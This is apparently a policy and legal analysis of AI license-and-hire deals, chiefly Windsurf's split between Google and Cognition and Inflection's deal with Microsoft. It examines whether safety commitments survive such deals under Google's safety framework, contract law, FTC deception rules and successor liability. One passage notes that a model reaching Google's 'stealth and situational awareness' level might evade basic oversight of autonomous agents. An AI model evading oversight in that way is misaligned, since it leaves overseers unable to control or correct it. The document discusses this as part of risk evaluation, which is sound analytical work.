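In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. That day, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement the next day, but none came, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. The deal failed partly because Microsoft, through its relationship with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property.

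OpenAI's exclusivity period had expired by Friday 11 July, when Google announced its own deal. Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025) reported that Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their colleagues were joining Google DeepMind to work on AI agents for coding, and that Windsurf would remain independent. Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive. On Monday 14 July, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Windsurf but did not disclose the price.

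Most reports put Google's payment at $2.4 billion but differ on what it covered. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes the whole sum as license fees for non-exclusive use of some of Windsurf's technology, with no stake in the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing The Information, reports that the sum also covers several years of pay for the people Google hired. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* divides the money about equally, with $1.2 billion for investors and $1.2 billion for the new hires. That split is unconfirmed but would fit earlier deals, in which the license fee served largely to pay off shareholders.

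SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure of $2.3 billion and reports that Windsurf declined OpenAI's offer. By other accounts, the offer expired.

### The employees Google did not hire

Windsurf had about 250 employees, and Google hired only "a small group" besides the founders, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla called Windsurf and similar cases "really bad examples of founders leaving their teams behind". His remark appears on the blog of Kilo, which sells a competing coding tool and so had an incentive to repeat it.

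Startup employees often accept shares in place of higher pay, expecting to profit if someone buys the company. Google did not buy Windsurf, so the deal did not automatically give Windsurf's employees that payout.

Cognition's chief executive offered better terms to the staff included in the purchase. In *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*, Wu (2025) promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds and waived their vesting cliffs. Suppose an employee earns 4,800 shares over four years but receives none until the end of the first year. After nine months, she would own 900 shares without the cliff and none with it. Wu also promised "fully accelerated vesting", but only for "work to date", so it is unclear whether she would have received any of the other 3,900.

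These terms probably helped Cognition as well as the staff. A remaining company needs people who know its product, and employees who had just watched their founders leave had little reason to stay for shares they might never own. But people who already own their shares can leave more easily, so the terms did not guarantee the team would stay together.

### What Google and Cognition each held

| | Google | Cognition |
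|---|---|---|
| People | Mohan, Chen and some of the research staff | Jeff Wang and most of the 250 employees |
| Intellectual property | A non-exclusive license to some of it | Ownership, including the trademark |
| Code | Probably a copy of at least part of it | The Windsurf IDE |
| Windsurf's own SWE models | Unclear | Probably all of them |
| Customers | None reported | More than 350 businesses, and hundreds of thousands of daily users |
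| Revenue | None reported | About $82 million a year |
| Customer data and contracts | None reported | Probably both, through the business it bought |

Cognition owns the technology but probably can't stop Google from using it, because a buyer of intellectual property is usually bound by licenses the seller already granted. Cognition has continued the SWE series of coding models, and its blog lists an early preview of SWE-1.6 from March 2026.

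The evidence that Google received code comes from Antigravity, the coding product it launched on 18 November 2025. Developers who examined the software found references to Cascade, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Google's Antigravity IDE Sparks Forking Debate* (2025). They suspected that Google had built Antigravity from Windsurf's code and not only from VS Code, the Microsoft editor that Windsurf was based on. The references don't show how much code Google used, but a team writing a new product from scratch would have had no reason to include them.

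Former Windsurf staff also worked on the product. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, points out that Kevin Hou, the engineer who presents Google's introductory video, came from Windsurf. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, calls the first version "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". Google redesigned the product in May 2026 and split it into two applications.

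If the CMA applied the test of economic continuity it used for Inflection, it would therefore find some continuity at both Google and Cognition. Some of Windsurf's researchers continued their work at Google, apparently with the same code, while the business continued at Cognition.

### What Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers

Google made both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so the people it hired from Windsurf joined a company with a published safety framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version at the end of July, according to the company's *Frontier safety* page.

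The framework covers severe risks from "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities that approach or exceed those of Google's other models. This standard is closer to the one in the September 2023 White House text than to the industry-wide standard Google accepted that July. A new Gemini model can be covered even if a competitor's model is stronger.

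Google looks for dangerous capabilities in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research together with misalignment (a model might work against human control). It sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm. The April version added "tracked capability levels" for significant but lesser harm in the weapons and misalignment areas.

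The process has four main steps:

1. Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it can exempt low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version again only if the version's new capabilities could undermine the original case for release.
2. Testers give the model suitable tools and computing power, so that they also measure what people could build with it. They then compare the results with the capability levels.
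3. If the model reaches a level, Google adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. For a critical level it also writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. An internal governance body decides whether to accept that risk. For misuse, the decision is required only before an outside release. For AI research and misalignment, it is also required before high-risk use inside Google.

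When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can count the added risk from its own model as low. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer followed the same rule, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, calls version 3.1 an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. It also criticizes the new governance section as thin and the framework as too dependent on internal judgment. The governance section is a single paragraph, which says that Google has clearly allocated responsibility for managing risks but does not name the people or committees responsible.

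### Whether the framework covers Antigravity

The framework covers models and doesn't mention Antigravity, which Google (2025) describes as a platform for agents that plan and carry out tasks across a developer's editor, terminal and browser. The framework applies to the Gemini models inside Antigravity but not to the rest of the product, including the rules on when an agent must ask permission before it acts.

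Google DeepMind's testers take tools into account, so they may learn something about what a Gemini agent could do in a product like Antigravity. But as with Amazon's Nova Act, tests for severe harm would not catch an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting a customer's database. Google says it has other safety practices for lesser risks, but a framework assessment would not show whether those practices work in Antigravity.

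Antigravity also runs other companies' models. At launch these included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to Open Source For You's *Google Forks VS Code To Launch Antigravity AI IDE*. Google's framework does not cover these models, though Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks.

Even for a Gemini model, the protection depends on Google's judgment of when to run the full tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, lists Antigravity among the places where customers can use the model. Google did not fully assess the model in every area. It relied on its results for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no critical level, and concluded that the new model had made no material gains in the areas the framework covers.

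The benchmark results on the same card make that conclusion less obvious:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (varied coding tasks) | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 63.9% |

Machine learning engineering is part of AI research, one of the framework's four areas, and a rise of 21 percentage points looks material. Google may still be right that the model is far from the critical level, which requires AI to have substantially accelerated progress in the field. But Google does not explain in the card why it did not treat the rise as material. It was more careful about cyberattacks. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an early-warning threshold for that risk, so Google ran extra tests and found the new model below the critical level.

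Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model, in October 2026. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety report runs to 217 pages and the model will also be available in Antigravity. Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, Argon was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model at the last of these levels might evade basic oversight, which matters in Antigravity because it lets agents work on their own. Google added safeguards and a system for monitoring agents.

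Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers independent outside testing for three kinds of misuse, and it reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. This work was unrelated to the Windsurf license and benefits users of every product that runs Argon, including Antigravity users who choose it.

### Safety documents at Windsurf and Cognition

Neither Windsurf nor Cognition made the White House commitments. They are not among the twelve developers that METR lists as having published a frontier safety framework, or among the companies that agreed in Seoul to publish one and then missed the deadline. So neither company had promised a government a safety report on its models, including the SWE series.

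Windsurf very probably had security obligations to its customers, since few large businesses would let an outside company's software read their code without them. But neither buyer publicly took on these obligations when it announced its deal. Wu's post covers the product, staff and revenue but does not mention safety or security. Google's statement to Fortune was about welcoming "top AI coding talent".

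In June 2026 Cognition's website linked to three sets of terms of service, a privacy policy, an acceptable-use policy, a data-processing addendum and a security page. Such documents usually cover how a company handles customers' data and what customers may do with its products. The list did not include a safety framework. Cognition may have published safety tests for an SWE model elsewhere, such as in a research post, and a company that builds specialized coding models may not need a framework as broad as Google's.

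A customer choosing between Windsurf and Antigravity in 2026 would have found more published testing for severe risks on the model behind Antigravity, at least when that model was Gemini. Customers with existing Windsurf contracts had to rely on Cognition to keep the promises in them.

### Contracts and the license

Cognition's purchase settled more of Windsurf's obligations than Google's license did, but how much more depends on the form of the purchase. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf, says Cognition acquired the intellectual property, product, trademark and full team. Cognition's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), also list the brand and the business. Neither firm specifies whether Cognition bought Exafunction's shares or only its assets.

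Suppose a bank had signed a three-year contract in which Windsurf promised not to train models on the bank's code and to report any security breach within three days. If Cognition bought the shares, Exafunction remained a party to the contract and was still bound by both promises. The contract did not need to be transferred, unless it gave the bank special rights when the company changed hands. If Cognition bought only the assets, it would have been bound by the promises if it took over the contract, which might have required the bank's consent. Otherwise the promises would normally have stayed with Exafunction, subject to the rules on successor liability.

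Either way, the bank could have enforced the contract against a company. Cognition also had a commercial reason to honor it, because such contracts produced the $82 million in revenue it was paying for.

Google would have owed the bank nothing under this contract, even if it had hired the engineer who designed the protections and held a copy of the same code. Its license may have imposed duties, such as keeping Windsurf's code confidential, but Google would have owed those to Windsurf. Google would have owed the bank anything under the license only if the terms said so, and the companies have not published them.

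## Whether a safety promise can be enforced after the staff and license have moved

A bank that had paid for Windsurf's software could sue if the company broke a promise in their contract. Inflection made its safety promises to governments and the public, who had paid nothing for them, so anyone trying to enforce one after March 2024 would have needed some other legal basis. To enforce one against Microsoft, they would also have needed a reason to hold Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promises. American law offers three main possibilities: contract, the ban on deceptive business practices, and successor liability.

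### Contract

In American law a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Suppose a federal agency had agreed to pay Inflection $1 million a year for access to Pi, on condition that Inflection red-team each new model and send the agency the results. If Inflection stopped testing, the agency could sue.

The White House commitments were not part of a bargain. The text offers the companies no money, government business or protection from regulation, and it describes only what they "intend" to do. A court would be unlikely to treat the publicity from a ceremony with the president as consideration, meaning something given in return for the eight promises. Inflection's October 2023 policy has the same weakness, because the British government asked for it but gave nothing in return, and English law also requires consideration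 for ordinary agreements.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise even if nothing was given in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. For example, a clinic might recommend Pi to its patients because Inflection promised safety documentation with each new model, then spend $50,000 moving them to another service when no documentation appears. The clinic would have a better case than the general public, but it would have to show that the promise was definite enough to rely on, and Inflection promised only "applicable" documentation. Even if the clinic won, the court might award it the $50,000 without ordering Inflection to publish anything.

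Microsoft is less likely than Inflection to be liable because it was not a party to any of Inflection's promises, and a company takes on another's contractual duties only if it agrees to. Microsoft did owe Inflection temporary engineering support under their transition agreement. If its engineers had neglected Pi's safety monitoring while they were responsible for it, Inflection might have had a claim. A Pi user could have a claim only if the two companies had meant the agreement to benefit users as well.

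Inflection and its shareholders had the most obvious legal claim over the loss of the company's safety staff, but Microsoft had paid them to waive it. The license was their best chance to protect the promises, because Inflection could have attached conditions to it, such as requiring Microsoft to red-team any product built on its models. The CMA redacted most of the license terms, so such a condition may exist, but normally only Inflection could enforce it.

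### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception has three elements:

- a company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

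Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also doesn't have to show that the company received anything in return for its promise, so section 5 suits public promises better than contract law does. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, so consumers have to use state laws, as Garcia did in Florida.

Inflection's July 2023 post about the White House commitments was still on its website in late June 2026. It describes the safety team's testing and the company's public list of known limitations in the present tense. Almost everyone who worked at Inflection at the time has since left. If the company no longer had a safety team, or no longer kept the list, a customer who took the post as current would be misled.

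By itself, Inflection's post is probably not a continuing claim. The company's best defense is the date at the top of the page. A reasonable reader would probably take a post dated 21 July 2023, about a White House event that day, as old news. Companies commonly keep past announcements online and do not usually have to update them. The FTC would have a stronger case if Inflection had linked to the post from a current product page or used it to win new customers, but there is no sign that it did either.

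Materiality would be easier to establish than falsity. The FTC generally presumes that a company's express claims matter to consumers, and safety testing could well matter to people who confide in a chatbot. Nobody outside Inflection knows how much testing White's team does, though the FTC could demand the records. Falsity would be easier to show for the list of limitations, which was supposed to be public.

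The post also makes promises, including one of a "forthcoming" safety paper. A company that honestly plans to publish a paper but doesn't has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC has treated some broken promises as misrepresentations, but those promises were much more specific.

Inflection could remove most of the remaining legal risk by deleting the post or marking it out of date. Deception law can therefore encourage a company to take down its promises without making it keep them. If the FTC brought a case and won, the usual first result would be an order about future conduct, with fines if the company later broke it.

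Microsoft is responsible under section 5 for its own statements and for any deception it takes part in. It did not write Inflection's post, and there is no sign that it told customers it would keep Inflection's promises. It could be liable for misdescribing its own safety work, for instance if it claimed to have screened a model under its Frontier Governance Framework when it hadn't, but that liability would not depend on the Inflection deal.

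According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC is now investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and expects to compel testimony and documents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Inflection is not known to be under investigation. The inquiry followed a series of security breaches by AI agents, so it is unlikely to focus mainly on a three-year-old blog post from a small company.

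### Successor liability

A company that buys another's assets generally does not take on the seller's debts and legal obligations. American courts recognize four main exceptions. State law governs most of these cases and the details vary, but the usual tests are similar:

| Exception | What courts look for | The Inflection deal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed, in words or by its conduct, to take on the seller's obligations | No such agreement in the published terms |
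| De facto merger | The seller's owners become part-owners of the buyer, its staff and business continue there, and the seller soon closes | Staff and some of the work moved, but investors kept their Inflection shares and the company stayed open |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is the seller in a new form, with the same owners and directors, and only one company is left | Microsoft had its own shareholders and board, and both companies survived |
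| Fraud | The parties arranged the deal to escape the seller's obligations, often at too low a price | A payment of about $650 million, and no sign of that purpose |

The de facto merger doctrine comes closest to applying, because nearly all the staff moved and carried on at least their consumer AI work. But many courts require continuity of ownership, which usually means that the seller's shareholders receive shares in the buyer. Inflection's investors reportedly received money instead. Microsoft's existing stake in Inflection doesn't meet the requirement, because it didn't give Inflection's shareholders any shares in Microsoft.

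The fraud exception would require evidence that Microsoft and Inflection designed the deal to escape Inflection's obligations. Wanting to avoid merger review, as the whistleblower alleged in the Covariant case, is a different motive. If Inflection had paid the whole license fee to its investors and left nothing for its creditors, the creditors might have had an argument. Instead, Inflection received a larger line of credit and was still operating more than two years later.

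A claimant would face two problems before reaching any of these exceptions. First, Microsoft took a non-exclusive license and Inflection still owned the technology, so a court might find that Microsoft had not bought any assets and that the rule did not apply. Second, if nobody could have sued Inflection over its White House commitments, Microsoft had no liability to inherit.

The CMA found economic continuity on the same facts because it asked a different question, whether part of Inflection's activities had moved. It did not think it mattered whether the employees resigned and signed new contracts with Microsoft or their existing contracts passed to Microsoft automatically, as they can under British rules that protect staff when a business changes hands. In its view, the "economic reality" was that the core of the team had moved.

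American successor liability law treats companies as separate legal persons except where that would be unfair. Inflection's survival was no obstacle for the CMA, but it would count heavily against successor liability, because anyone with a claim could still sue the company that made the promise.

The CMA's finding allowed it to review the deal, which it then cleared, whereas a finding of successor liability would make Microsoft responsible for obligations it had not agreed to take on and might not have known about. Courts therefore have good reason to be stricter than the CMA.

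American labor law has a test closer to the British one. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a new company had to bargain with its predecessor's union because it had hired most of its workforce from the predecessor and continued substantially the same business. No similar rule covers safety promises, and the labor-law duty exists to protect the workers who moved rather than the old company's customers.

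### Privacy promises after a change of owner

The FTC has said several times that a company's privacy promises carry over to the new owner when it is sold. Two cases, from 2000 and 2014, are useful precedents, although neither produced a court ruling on the point.

The first concerned Toysmart, an online toy retailer. From September 1999, its privacy policy stated that the company would never share customers' information with third parties. The company collected names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences and family profiles that included children's names and birthdates. When it ran out of money in 2000, it tried to sell its customer database with its other assets. The FTC sued that July, alleging that the policy had been deceptive, and announced a settlement the same month.

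The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell its customer list only together with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that expressly agreed to be Toysmart's "successor-in-interest" for the data. The buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy and get customers' active consent before using their existing data in new ways. If the bankruptcy court did not approve a sale or reorganization within a year, Toysmart would have to destroy the data.

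The commissioners approved these terms by three votes to two, and the dissenters thought them too weak. Anthony argued in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* that requiring a buyer in the "family commerce market" did not adequately protect privacy, and she wanted customers to have notice and a choice before any transfer. Orson Swindle opposed any sale because Toysmart had promised customers that it would "never" share their information.

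State attorneys general also thought a sale would break the promise, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. In August 2000 the bankruptcy judge put off ruling on the settlement until an acceptable buyer came forward, and none did. Bronski, Chen and colleagues (2001) report in *FTC vs. Toysmart* that Buena Vista Internet Group, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart, agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the database destroyed. Because no buyer ever took on Toysmart's promise, the settlement is more useful as an example of drafting than as proof that such a transfer works.

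The second case was Facebook's $19 billion purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014). The FTC pointed out on its business blog that WhatsApp had promised its users more privacy than Facebook promised its own. Both companies had said that WhatsApp's practices would stay the same. In April 2014 Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, warned both companies in a letter that if WhatsApp broke its promises after the sale, both could be violating section 5, and Facebook could also be violating an FTC order from an earlier privacy case.

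Rich's letter was a warning from a senior official, not a decision by the commissioners. In guidance quoted in the Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*, the FTC repeated the principle that after an acquisition, a company must either handle data as originally promised or get permission from the people who received the promise. The letter evidently didn't settle the matter, since the Center for Digital Democracy (2016) later complained to the FTC that WhatsApp was changing how it used existing data and giving users only 30 days to opt out, without asking for their active consent.

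### Why promises about data carry over more easily

*Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* argues that Toysmart's obligation to its customers survived the company's failure, partly because they had already handed over their information on the basis of its promise. They had never agreed to give that information to a buyer that wasn't bound by the same promise.

A promise about data also applies to something identifiable, the database. Whoever holds it can decide not to sell it and ask the people listed in it for permission to use their data in a new way. IAPP's *Keeping Promises* describes a line of FTC cases in which changing the use of old data was an unfair practice even though the privacy policy allowed for changes. The FTC can therefore act in some cases without proving deception.

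Inflection promised in 2023 to document each new model, before the later models existed. No customer had supplied anything for those models in reliance on the promise, and Inflection had no list of people whose consent it could seek if it wanted to stop documenting new models. A model that Microsoft developed from scratch in 2026 could draw on what the former Inflection team had learned, but it would be hard to say which of Inflection's promises applied to it.

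The FTC made a similar distinction even for privacy. According to the FTC, Rich told Facebook and WhatsApp that they needed users' consent to materially change how they used data they had already collected. For data they collected later, she only recommended letting users opt out.

Inflection's existing models fall in between. Like Toysmart's database, the weights of Inflection-2.5 were an identifiable asset, and Microsoft probably received a copy. A promise to protect those weights or monitor their use could in principle transfer with them. But Thompson's argument applies much less strongly to the weights, because Pi's users had not entrusted them to Inflection the way Toysmart's customers had entrusted their family details to Toysmart.

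The deal probably did not affect any promises Inflection had made about users' conversations. Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred Pi's users or their data and that it had no plan to move the users to its own products. Inflection still held the data and remained responsible for it.

### A clause that would have covered the deal

FTC orders typically apply to a company and its "successors and assigns", and require the company to report changes such as a sale, merger or dissolution. The 2023 White House text has nothing similar. Copying the standard wording would not have been enough, however, because Microsoft was probably not Inflection's successor in the legal sense. The clause would have to describe a license-and-hire deal and, as in the Toysmart settlement, require the other company to accept the obligations expressly. For instance:

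1. These commitments apply to the company and its successors and assigns.
2. A "covered deal" is one in which another company obtains a license to the company's models and, within 12 months, hires at least half of the people who build or test them.
3. At least 30 days before signing a covered deal, the company will notify the Commerce Department and publish a list of who will carry out each commitment afterwards.
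4. The company will grant the license only if the other company agrees in writing to keep these commitments for the licensed models and any models derived from them. The Commerce Department may enforce that agreement.
5. The company remains responsible for every model it continues to offer.
6. Nothing in this clause limits where an employee may work.

The Inflection deal would have easily met the definition, since Microsoft licensed the models and hired almost all of about 70 employees. The companies signed their transition agreement on 18 March 2024, so notice would have been due by 17 February, two weeks before their 1 March letter of intent. If Inflection had given notice on 1 March, it could have signed no earlier than 31 March. That 13-day delay would have been a small burden on a $650 million deal.

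The published list would probably have been the most useful part. For each commitment, Inflection would have had to name a remaining employee, a planned recruit or a Microsoft engineer on loan, or admit it had nobody. The government and Pi's users would have learned before the deal whether anyone was going to test the next model.

The fourth paragraph would have achieved less than it seems to. Microsoft would have accepted the White House commitments for Inflection-2.5, but the five model-specific pledges covered only models beyond the industry frontier, which Inflection-2.5 was not. The clause also would not have covered models that Microsoft built from scratch. The research on personal AI would still have depended on Inflection, which had promised it only in its own October policy.

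If the White House had put this clause in a voluntary document, Inflection could have ignored it without breaking any law. But if Inflection had complied, Microsoft's acceptance would have been part of a contract, given in exchange for the license. If Microsoft had also announced its acceptance publicly, the FTC could have treated a failure to comply as deception.

The threshold of one half is a compromise. Amazon hired two-thirds of Adept's staff and a quarter of Covariant's. If both startups had been signatories, the threshold would probably have covered the Adept deal but not the Covariant one. A 20% threshold would cover more such deals, but also some ordinary recruiting by companies that happened to license a model from the same startup. Meta's investment in Scale would not be covered at any threshold, since it appears not to have included a license.

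### The Seoul text and the 2026 accord

The Seoul commitments don't contain a successor clause either. The UK government's announcement names the "organisations" that agreed to them but does not mention successors, assignees or a change of control. The commitments do require signatories to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping their promises, and to explain publicly any change in how they approach them. A signatory that lost nearly all its staff in a license-and-hire deal would have trouble meeting the first requirement, and might have to disclose its difficulties under the second. Inflection signed two months after its own deal, too late for these duties to affect the deal.

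The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump posted on Truth Social, also appears to have no wording about successors. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* describe each company as responsible for "its own technology". An outside auditor is to assess each company's controls, and an independent board committee is to oversee them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

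A board committee has one advantage in a license-and-hire deal, because directors can stay when the staff leave. Hoffman stayed on Inflection's board throughout. A committee that included him could have asked what had happened to the safety team, but it couldn't have done the testing itself.

The accord's wording is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments in other respects. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that there are no penalties or deadlines. She also reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where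 the other executives agreed to the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord therefore covers neither of the companies that hired staff from Inflection, Adept and Covariant.

Legislation could leave the same gap. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines a company's affiliates as entities connected to it by control. Microsoft did not control Inflection after the deal, so a duty that extended only to Inflection's affiliates would not have reached Microsoft. To cover such deals, Congress would have to mention licenses and mass hiring explicitly.

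### The effect on workers

The main objection to a clause like this is that it would make changing jobs harder. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring Inflection's employees was part of a free and competitive labor market. If hiring a team brought legal obligations, an employer might offer lower pay or hire only 49% of the staff. Employees of a failing startup would be hurt most, because a large company's offer may be their best way out. The burden would also fall on people who had never worked on safety and had no say in their employer's promises.

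The clause would not bind employees, so an engineer could still resign and join a competitor the next day. It would apply only when the hiring company also wanted a license, which it has to negotiate with the startup rather than with individual workers. Microsoft was already willing to pay Inflection about $30 million for a waiver covering the hiring. Microsoft had also made the same White House commitments and had its own testing staff, so extending those commitments to a few licensed models would probably have cost little by comparison.

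This reply doesn't completely answer the objection. A smaller company without a testing team might decide the license was no longer worth having and withdraw its job offers too. The government could avoid that by dropping the hiring test and attaching the commitments to the license alone. That version would discourage hiring much less, but it would also apply to ordinary licensing deals in which nobody moved. It would still not cover the models that the former Inflection team later built at Microsoft.
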